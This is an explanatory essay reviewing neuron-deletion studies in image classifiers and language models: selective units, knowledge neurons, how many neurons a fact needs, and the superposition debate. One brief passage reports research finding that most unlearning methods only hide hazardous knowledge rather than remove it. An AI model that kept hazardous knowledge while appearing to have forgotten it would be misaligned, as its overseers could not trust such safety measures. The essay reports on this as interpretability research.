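Some class will always come last out of 365, so the largest drop in accuracy could be due to chance. Suppose a deletion has no special effect on any class but changes 10 of the 200 test answers in each, with changes for the better and for the worse equally likely. The worst class would then lose nearly 5 points by chance. The reported losses of 15 to 50 points are much larger, and the classes that lost the most accuracy also matched what the deleted unit responded to.

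In a more demanding control, Zhou and colleagues deleted random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer. Deleting a single unit did more harm to the worst-hit class than deleting a random direction. This would not be expected if the layer spread its information about each class evenly over its units, so the classes were to some extent aligned with single units.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the main DeepMind result. Deleting more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. Both can be true because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. If deleting a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 30 points, the average falls by only 0.08 points, so the unit looks less than half as important as one whose deletion reduces accuracy on every class by 0.2 points.

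Deleting a single unit rarely eliminated a network's ability to recognize a class, but deleting a small group came closer. Zhou and colleagues deleted units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given scene. On average across all the scenes, deleting five units lowered accuracy on the chosen scene by about 28 points, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40. Deleting the same number of units at random had a negligible effect.

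### Twenty units for ski resorts

Two years later, several of the same researchers extended this work to VGG-16, another convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 365 scenes (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*). They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much deleting each one hurt recognition of a particular scene. They used training images for the ranking and measured the drop in recognition on other images.

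The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives two scores. The first measures how well the network tells ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally, so guessing gives 50%. The second measures how often it names the right scene out of 365, where guessing gives 0.27%.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
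|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the 20 units most important for recognizing ski resorts, about 4% of the layer, left the network barely better than guessing at that task, while its overall accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. With the other 492 units removed instead, the network could still recognize ski resorts but could do almost nothing else. The pattern was similar across scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for each scene in turn reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

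These 20 units also help the network recognise scenes other than ski resorts. An average fall of 0.7 points across 365 classes adds up to about 255 points, and ski resorts can account for at most 100 of them. Other scenes, presumably ones that also contain snow, mountains or trees, must have lost more than 100 points between them. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes were easier to interpret than units important to one class or none. This fits the compositional code that Olah describes, in which losing the units for a few parts can make one scene unrecognisable and leave most others nearly intact.

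Bau and colleagues also deleted units from a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units most specific to trees reduced the tree area by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also be able to produce trees.

### Early and late layers

The studies disagreed partly because their results came from different layers of the network. Bau and colleagues worked on the last convolutional layer, where Zhou and colleagues also found their most striking losses. The DeepMind group's negative correlation came mainly from early layers.

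In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos and colleagues (2023) divided a 50-layer ImageNet network into four blocks and deleted each block's units from most to least class-selective. This reduced overall accuracy less than deleting units in random order in the first three blocks, but more in the last block. The last block feeds the network's final decision, so information about particular classes would naturally be found there.

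The selective units in the earlier blocks seem to be left over from the start of training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell in every block except the last. Deleting selective units did more damage while selectivity was high than it did later. When Ranadive and colleagues suppressed selectivity from the beginning, the network learned markedly less well, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Deleting a unit from a finished network can therefore have little effect even though training depended on units like it.

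Leavitt and Morcos (2020, *Selectivity considered harmful*) changed class selectivity during training, instead of deleting units afterwards, by adding a term to the training objective that either discouraged or encouraged it. Discouraging selectivity raised the accuracy of one network by over 2%. In another, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Encouraging it lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Networks evidently don't need highly selective units to classify images well, but a network that already uses such units can still lose the ability to recognize a class when someone deletes them, as the ski resort experiment shows.

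### What dropout and batch normalisation change

Training can also make a network more tolerant of deletion. The most direct method is dropout, which switches off a different random subset of neurons at each training step. Engineers introduced it to stop networks from memorising their training data, and they normally turn it off after training. Because dropout trains the network with neurons missing, it might be expected to produce graceful degradation.

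Morcos and colleagues found that training with dropout gives only limited protection against deleting units. They trained networks to classify digits with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, using either true or shuffled labels. All the networks lost very little accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly, while those trained on true labels kept much more of it.

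Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can withstand dropout by storing just enough copies of the same information. If three units each hold a copy, randomly deleting 30% of the units destroys all three copies only 2.7% of the time, but deleting 80% destroys them 51% of the time. On this account, dropout produces enough redundancy for the amount of deletion used in training, and any tolerance beyond that comes from having learned a general rule.

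Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, varied dropout in training and deletion in testing separately. Their networks recognised handwritten digits and had two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 neurons. They defined the breaking point as the share of deleted neurons above which training on more images increases the damaged network's error instead of reducing it. With 10% dropout in training, that point came at about 60% deletion. To withstand 70% deletion, a network needed about 25% dropout, but networks trained with more than about 70% dropout failed to learn at all. The error showed a clear breaking point, but accuracy declined too gradually for Pan and colleagues to locate one.

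Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of AlexNet with 50% dropout in its last convolutional layer. Deleting single units from that layer then did far less damage to the worst-hit class, because the information about each class was spread over more units. This is close to the even erosion that Hinton and colleagues described in 1986. But the network was 2% less accurate, and fewer of the layer's units responded to anything recognisable. The layer before it also became more vulnerable to the loss of particular classes, apparently because some of the specialisation had moved there.

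Batch normalisation has a similar effect, although it deletes no units. It makes deep networks easier to train by rescaling each unit's signals to a standard average and spread. Morcos and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with it withstood random deletion much better than those trained without it, and that their units were less selective. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, it also reduced the damage that deleting a single unit did to particular classes.

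### Silencing face units in a network that never saw a label

All of these classifiers learned from labelled classes, so the labels may have created the specialised units. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested an AlexNet trained without labels. It was trained only to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph and distinguishable outputs for different photographs.

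To find specialised units, the researchers borrowed a procedure from brain scanning. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and looked for units that responded significantly more to one of the first four categories than to the others. They then trained a simple readout to sort the network's outputs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Before they deleted any units, the correct class was among the readout's top five predictions 61.5% of the time.

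When Prince and colleagues silenced every face-selective unit, accuracy on the ten most affected classes fell by an average of 53.2 points. ImageNet has no class for faces, but the affected classes included several breeds of dog, as well as seat belts and cradles, which tend to appear in photographs with people. Silencing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. The researchers chose the most affected classes using one set of images and measured the losses on another.

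Activity in the intact network also predicted the damage. The more strongly a class had activated the face-selective units before the lesion, the more accuracy it lost afterwards. Across the 1,000 classes, the correlation between activation and change in accuracy was −0.61. The average for the four kinds of unit was −0.57, so prior activity accounts for about a third of the variation in the losses. When Prince and colleagues silenced the same number of random units, the correlation was close to zero.

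These lesions removed far more than one unit. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. But silencing only the most face-selective 1% of units in each layer gave nearly the same correlation (−0.54). The losses from different lesions were also largely unrelated, so the network shows dissociations of the kind that neuropsychologists look for. As in Plaut and Shallice's network, nobody had built in a separate part for any of these categories, and here the training objective did not include them either.

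### Newer networks

More recent studies have found selective losses in both convolutional networks and transformers. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) deleted a unit that responded mainly to cats' eyes from a 50-layer convolutional network, and the affected classes were mostly cats. They report a similar pattern in ViT-B/16, an image transformer. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traced groups of connected units for particular concepts in CLIP-ViT, a transformer that matches pictures with text. Deleting these groups lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for deleting the same number of random units.

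In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) repeated the face experiment in a model that handles images, sound and text. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the part that processes images almost eliminated the model's ability to identify faces, but largely spared its ability to identify bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for any of those three categories had almost no effect on identifying faces. Extra training had arranged this model's units on a simulated sheet and encouraged neighbours to respond alike. The resulting clusters are easier to target, but AlKhamissi and colleagues note that similar deletions are possible in models without them.

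Deleting neurons can also improve a model's performance on some classes. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), an audio model that sorted music by genre had 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz. Deleting them affected performance on particular genres more clearly than deleting random neurons did, but it also made the model better at recognising country and pop. Such gains offset losses elsewhere, so an average over all the genres can understate the damage, even when there are only a few genres.

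## How many neurons must be removed before a language model loses a fact

Deleting 20 units left Bau and colleagues' image classifier barely able to recognise ski resorts. A language model can recall many separate facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and it might lose these one at a time in the same way. In 2021, researchers from Peking University and Microsoft traced each of thousands of facts to about four neurons. In a November 2026 study, researchers had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons to remove most of the facts they tested. The gap between these results is smaller than it looks, because the 2021 researchers decided in advance roughly how many neurons to find for each fact, and switching those off rarely made the model lose the fact completely.

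### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a model that predicts missing words. Their version had 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. They gave it sentences with the answer left out, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The sentences covered 27,738 facts and 34 relations (kinds of fact, such as capitals and birthplaces), with about nine wordings for each relation.

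They treated the MLP block as a memory. A neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern, and its outgoing weights then add a fixed vector to the residual stream. To find the neurons that matter for a fact, they scored each neuron at the position of the blank by

w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα,

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activity on the sentence and P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that activity. In practice they raised the activity from zero to normal in 20 steps and added up the changes in P. Taken as written, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability that the answer loses when this neuron alone goes to zero. If silencing a neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 46% to 40%, the neuron scores 0.06.

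For each wording, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose score was more than a fifth of the highest. They then discarded neurons that passed for too few wordings, since those might respond to a turn of phrase and not to the fact. They first required a neuron to pass for 70% of the wordings, then raised or lowered this threshold until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. Because they adjusted the threshold to reach that range, the resulting average of 4.13 can't show how many neurons a fact needs.

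Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03%, and doubling their activity raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues picked about as many neurons only for being the most active, zeroing them lowered the probability by just 1.47%. But a 29% fall takes an answer from a probability of 50% to about 35%, which is often still enough to make it the model's most probable answer.

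Two facts of the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different relations. Silencing the neurons for Ireland's capital should therefore do some harm to the model's recall of other capitals but little to its recall of birthplaces. Dai and colleagues used this overlap to try to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts and set their outgoing weights to zero.

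| Relation erased | Its perplexity before | Its perplexity after | Rise | Rise for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 106.6% | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 36.7% | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 128.2% | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | 141.2% | 10.1% |

The damage was clearly selective, since perplexity rose at least eight times as much for the erased relation as for the others. But "erased" overstates the loss. A perplexity of 28 means that BERT typically gave the correct answer a probability of 1 in 28, so for citizenship that probability fell from about 3.6% to 2.6%. For birthplaces it was about 1 in 1,450 before the operation, so BERT had little knowledge of most of them to lose. The last column also averages many relations and could hide a larger loss in one of them.

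Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the outgoing weights of about four neurons. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new answer of the same type, such as another city. BERT then gave the new answer 34.4% of the time, compared with never when they edited random neurons. In 51.5% of cases, BERT still gave the old answer, even though the neurons thought to store it had been edited to favor the new one.

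### The same method applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to a rule of grammar rather than a fact about the world. In "Carl cures those horses", the word before "horses" has to be plural. Using 1,000 sentence pairs of this kind, they searched BERT for the neurons behind the choice between the singular "this" or "that" and the plural "these" or "those". They found one neuron shared by the two singular words and another shared by the two plural ones. Silencing these neurons shifted the probabilities of words that express number, but had only a limited effect on whether the model preferred the right word to the wrong one.

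Finding grammar this way shows that the search picks out any neuron that makes a particular word more likely in a particular setting, whatever the reason. Niu and colleagues report that the patterns it finds also depend on superficial cues, such as how often words occur together. The knowledge neurons may still be related to facts, since a network could use the same neurons for both grammar and facts.

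Niu and colleagues added two tests of whether an edit changes knowledge or only wording. If an edit makes a model name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. And if an edit changes the model's answer about who treats toothache, its answer for "tooth pain" should change to match. The edits they examined failed both tests. Those edits were made with a different method, ROME, which rewrites weights in an MLP block and leaves the neurons switched on, so the failures do not apply directly to silenced neurons. Earlier work that they cite had found a similar weakness. Edits carried over to a rephrased sentence about 90% of the time, but only about 50% of the time to a consequence, such as the city where someone studied after an edit to which university they attended.

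Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. If so, deleting neurons would damage a model's ability to produce certain words in certain contexts, which would look like forgetting on a test of facts.

### One neuron for two Johns

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study carried out as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream into words that the model may go on to produce. The lens can also reveal words that a model uses only to reach an answer. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* introduces it with a question that asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Answering requires the unstated word "spider".

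In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. On both questions, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", although an automatically written description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

Each neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and the product can be negative. This neuron's gate opens only when the product is negative, so the neuron adds the negative of its outgoing vector, and this reversed vector promotes "John".

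The John neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition, because it responds to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap instead counted how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The John neuron isn't among those cases, because it contributes one concept in two settings. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in another model have a single dominant role. The J-lens expresses a neuron's contribution in words, so it is presumably less suited to roles that can't be expressed in particular words.

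Removing the John neuron should weaken both answers, by an amount that depends on how far "John" was ahead. A language model gives every candidate word a score, and a lead of d points over a rival means odds of e^d to 1. Suppose the neuron adds one point to "John" on each question, and "John" leads its only serious rival by 4 points on the Gospel and by 1.5 on the program. Removing the neuron lowers the probability of "John" from 98% to 95% on the Gospel and from 82% to 62% on the program, so "John" is still the most likely answer to both. If the lead on the program had been only half a point, the model would now give a different answer. In a test, it would appear to have lost a fact about hacking software and kept the one about the Bible, even though the neuron contributed equally to both.

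The leads and the size of the push in this example are invented. Shone and Dunlap observed that the neuron adds "John" on both questions. Because its output is part of the sum, removing it would weaken both answers unless later layers made up for the loss, and few layers remain after layer 28 of the model's 32. Probably neither answer would change, but this is a guess, based on the model having hundreds of thousands of other neurons, some of which probably also add "John" on these questions.

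Removing the neuron should also matter less when the question gives the program's name and asks what John the Ripper does, because the answer is about passwords. A model without the neuron might then be slightly worse at naming the program but no worse at explaining it. This would fit Niu and colleagues' view that these neurons control the expression of words.

### From 44 to 273 neurons

Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a whole fact wrong. According to a Chinese press report on the research, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 15 of 18 test facts took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove. As the researchers switched off more of the neurons involved in a fact, the probability of the first token of the correct answer fell gradually.

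In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model with the John neuron, 273 neurons would be 0.06% of the about 460,000 in the MLP blocks. Removing that many at random would probably do very little, since *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports that the same model's test scores fell to zero only after nearly 10% of its units were removed at random. So a fact is spread over many more neurons than Dai and colleagues' search returned, but still over a tiny part of the network.

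The neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. When the researchers intervened on those that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model replaced Gabriel García Márquez with Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The remaining neurons apparently still made a Latin American author likely, and Borges fitted best. This mistake resembles the semantic errors of the reading network that Hinton and Shallice damaged. According to 新智元, Shone and Dunlap suggest that some of the false statements language models make in normal use may arise in the same way, when a plausible answer replaces a missing piece of knowledge.

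If neurons' contributions to an answer simply add up, removing neurons would gradually lower the probability of the correct answer and then suddenly change the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer leads its closest rival by 5 points, and each of many neurons contributes 0.05 of a point to that lead. The model would keep giving the correct answer until about 100 of those neurons were removed.

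| Neurons removed | Lead | Probability of the correct answer against its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 99% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 80 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 120 | −1.0 | 27% |

The correct answer can lose half its lead over the next most likely answer with hardly any visible effect. A test that records only the model's first choice would show no change until about the hundredth deletion, when the answer is suddenly lost, even though the damage to the fact builds up gradually.

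The number of neurons also depends on how far the correct answer leads the nearest wrong one. If that lead were 10 points instead of 5, the same example would need 200 deletions. Some of the sixfold range from 44 to 273 may therefore reflect how firmly the model had learned each fact, or how strong the nearest wrong answer was, rather than how widely the fact was spread. Each count is only an upper limit on the smallest number needed, because a better choice of neurons might succeed with fewer.

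Concepts related to one fact are also related to others. A neuron that promotes Latin American writers would help with García Márquez's other novels and with Borges's stories, so removing it should harm those too. The 44 to 273 neurons are better understood as a set whose loss is enough to change one answer than as neurons used only for that fact. To measure how selective the loss is, researchers would need to test closely related facts, because an average over general knowledge would show little.

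Minor side effects alone don't show that a method has found the neurons that carry a particular fact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compared ways of finding these neurons in models that handle both images and text. Targeting the neurons chosen by one earlier method affected other knowledge the least, but it also suppressed the intended knowledge less.

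The claim that the neurons are related to the fact needs its own control, since among several hundred neurons some will look relevant to almost anything. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, even methods that intervene on a network can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The switch to Borges is stronger evidence than the labels, because nobody had to judge whether a neuron's meaning was close enough to the fact.

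### Why a search can miss a fact's other neurons

Dai and colleagues' score can miss redundant neurons. In the two-node example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, either node can replace the other, so both would score zero. A search using this score would discard both, even though the output depends entirely on the pair.

The problem also affects more recent methods. *CLUE* (2025), a study of making models forget chosen material, notes that a gradient-based method often has difficulty finding equivalent paths of this either/or kind. The neurons it finds tend to be the ones without a substitute. That could help explain why BERT so often kept its old answer after Dai and colleagues rewrote the top-scoring neurons. Another possible reason is that they scored neurons only at the blank, while a model may retrieve some of what it needs earlier, when it processes "Ireland".

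Switching off neurons in growing groups avoids much of this problem, because the group eventually includes the substitutes. But the results so far don't distinguish between two ways a fact could be spread across neurons. The spread could be additive, where every neuron contributes a little and each deletion weakens recall slightly, or either/or, where any one of several routes is enough to recall the fact and deletions have no effect until the last route is removed. The gradual fall that Shone and Dunlap observed suggests that additive spread plays a large part, although many small either/or groups could produce a similar curve.

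### Recalling a fact and using it

A model can also keep a fact but lose the ability to use it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tested models with a separate memory, divided into parts called experts, by deleting a random share of the memory's parameters. The test questions asked for either a single fact or a new combination of two facts.

| Share of memory deleted | Single facts correct | New two-fact combinations correct |
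|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 80.7% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 2.0% |

Forgotten facts can't account for this difference. With half the memory deleted, the models should still recall both facts about 63% of the time if the two failed independently (0.791 × 0.791). Multiplying this by the original success rate on combinations gives an expected score of about 50%, compared with the observed 2.0%. With a quarter deleted, the expected score is 80%, compared with 52.4%. The models could still state the facts when asked, but evidently couldn't supply them in a form that the next step could use.

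An ordinary language model can also depend on different neurons for each step when it combines facts. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora, Wu and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry the step from city to state (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Damage to those neurons could make the model fail the longer question while leaving it able to say that Austin is the capital of Texas.

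### Whether a fact has a location

None of the experiments found a fact stored in a local code, meaning a few neurons whose deletion would remove that fact and nothing else. Rewriting about four neurons in BERT left the old answer in place more than half the time, and facts of the same relation shared some neurons. In the 2026 study, most facts survived until dozens or hundreds of neurons were turned off.

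Niu and colleagues argue that MLP neurons hold no knowledge at all, and they are right that the early evidence was weak. Their view fits the John neuron well, since a push towards "John" carries no information about passwords or Gospels. It fits the switch to Borges less well. A model that had lost only its habit of producing the words "García Márquez" might have fallen back on any common name, but this one produced the name of a writer from the same continent and century. The disagreement is partly about how to define knowledge, and counting neurons can't settle that.

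The results best fit Shone and Dunlap's own description, in which a model recalls a fact through several interpretable paths. Their other experiments suggest that neurons far apart in the network can support the same answer, because a neuron's output mostly kept its meaning when they moved it to a different layer. The paths are partly redundant, and many of their neurons also help the model recall other facts. Deleting a few of these neurons slightly weakens recall of every fact that depends on them, and the first facts the model gets wrong on a test will be those whose correct answers have the smallest lead over the alternatives.

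However, a wrong answer does not show that the model has lost every path to the right one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that most of the methods tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. The model that answered "Borges" may likewise still have ranked García Márquez second.

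## Switching off most of a language model's neurons at once

Researchers usually had to remove dozens or hundreds of neurons to make a language model lose one fact. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reported switching off, for each token, more than nine in ten of the neurons they examined. The model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%. They switched off a different set for each token, so a neuron that was off for one could be on for the next, and the result doesn't show that most neurons are spare.

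### Keeping the strongest 320 neurons

The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. It is a mixture of experts, which means its MLP blocks consist of many smaller parts called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts to run. One more, the shared expert, runs on every token.

In each layer, the experts that the router picks for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activity, chosen separately for each token, and set the other 3,776 to zero. They did not change the shared expert.

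Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives that token a probability of 13.5%, and a 2.9% rise in loss lowers this to 12.8%. Nobody would notice if the loss rose equally on every token. But the average would rise just as much if the probabilities of 99 out of 100 tokens stayed the same and the probability of the remaining one fell 330-fold.

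A small rise in loss can also cancel the gains from much of a model's training. Bushnaq (2024) made this point in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* about sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a larger number of rarely active features. Inserting one into a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The 2.9% rise is probably much milder. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, the lowest possible loss is 1.7, and each doubling of computing power removes a tenth of the gap between them. A 2.9% rise would then be equivalent to training the model with about a third of the computing power.

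The 7.8% figure leaves out the shared expert, whose neurons the test never switched off. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included the shared expert and found that about 18% of the neurons were still running. That implies the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons per layer, which would be more than half of those left on. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, so it is still sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

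Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning separately, with "double-negative activations", so switching off the neurons had evidently damaged it despite the small change in loss. Each neuron multiplies two numbers, and the name presumably refers to cases where both are negative. One of the numbers, the gate, first passes through a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged but squeezes every negative value into the range from 0 to about −0.28. The product of two negative numbers is therefore positive but usually small. A rule that keeps only the strongest activity would discard most of these products, whether or not the model needs them.

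A few bad tokens would also harm reasoning the most. Loss measures each prediction on existing text, so one bad prediction doesn't affect the words that follow. But a model that reasons builds on its own words, so one wrong digit can make the rest of its reasoning wrong.

### One main job for each neuron

The experiment is part of Cammarata's argument, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026), that researchers were wrong to think of neurons as tangles of unrelated concepts. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. In preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

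These figures are much higher than earlier ones. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could explain about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the increase, but warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one job or several is partly a matter of judgment.

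Much of the essay concerns InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that supplied the best-known examples of confusing neurons. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes, according to a Chinese press account, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026). It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes and to jets of water from fireboats, and round objects suppress it.

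InceptionV1 had also supplied the standard example of superposition in a real network, a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019. The superposition account requires later neurons to recover the car signal from that combination, but Cammarata reports that none do. The supposed dog neurons reportedly respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as both cars and dogs do.

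Cammarata calls the usual cause of such mixtures recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Because a researcher could make up a chain of associations between almost any two things, the explanation is more convincing where Cammarata watched neurons change during training than where the only evidence is the finished neuron.

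Superposition should be strongest when a network has far more to represent than it has room for, so the most direct test made a network short of neurons. Cammarata replaced a layer of 480 neurons in InceptionV1 with a layer of ten and retrained the network from scratch. Cammarata reported that all ten neurons were easy to interpret but covered broader categories. One of them replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Cammarata found the same pattern in versions of an improved InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. In small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in large versions, several more specific neurons replaced it.

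If that pattern is general, a network's size should affect how specific its losses are. Deleting a neuron from the small network would impair its recognition of cars in general, while deleting one from the large network might affect only one kind of car. But Cammarata's evidence comes from image models, and he presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

Tigges and colleagues give more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the model had to predict a neuron's activity token by token from the description alone. Where the neuron was strongly active, replacing its real activity with these predictions repaired 73% of the damage from switching it off,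 measured against the most that such a repair could achieve. They accept, though, that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### The case for superposition

According to the superposition account, a language model has to deal with more people, places, words and rules than it has room for, but almost all of them are irrelevant to any one sentence. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data that also had many features, with few present in any one example. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions, and could calculate with them in this form, at least in some limited cases. This led to the strongest version of the hypothesis, that a real network is a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which each neuron stands for a single thing.

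In theory, this idea works well when few features are active at once. Each feature can be given a random direction in a space of n dimensions and read by measuring how far the network's activity points in that direction. An active feature adds 1 to its own reading, and k other active features together add a random error with a standard deviation of about √(k/n). With 4,000 dimensions and 40 other active features, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the reading is clear, but with 1,000 it is 0.5 and mistakes become common. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with n, so the space can hold far more than n features.

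If each simulated neuron depends on many real ones, damaging the network should weaken all its abilities evenly, as Hinton and colleagues described in 1986.

Two later papers support the hypothesis. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that networks lay concepts on top of one another and that sparse coding, the mathematical idea behind sparse autoencoders, can separate them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even a researcher who had identified every feature correctly would face interference, because all the features have to pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Reading one feature then picks up traces of others, which can make unrelated features look connected. They trained a one-layer transformer to study these connections,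 and much of their argument would hold even if every MLP neuron turned out to be simple.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that in a well-trained model close to full capacity, the residual stream compresses features in something like superposition but the MLP neurons do not. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more, that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. If Linsefors is right, deleting one neuron would tend to harm a few identifiable things, while deleting one dimension of the residual stream would weaken a great many.

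*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although both sides sometimes treat polysemantic neurons as evidence about superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features, "cat" and "car". For a cat it sets the neurons to 1 and 1, and for a car to 1 and −1. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the network has no more features than neurons and the features do not interfere. Deleting the second neuron would make a cat and a car look identical, so in this network polysemantic neurons make the damage worse even without superposition.

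The superposition account also has a weakness, because it assumes that a concept is a direction and that adding more of the direction means more of the concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's activity to change its behaviour, that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. The directions in a real model can therefore be much less orderly than those in the toy networks. This is evidence against a simple form of superposition, but it doesn't show that neurons are better units.

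### Two codes that pass the same test

The 2.9% result counts against one version of the superposition account. If the model represented every concept as a faint pattern over thousands of neurons, dropping the weakest 92.2% of their activity should have done much more damage. The result doesn't rule out overlapping codes in which each concept uses only a few neurons.

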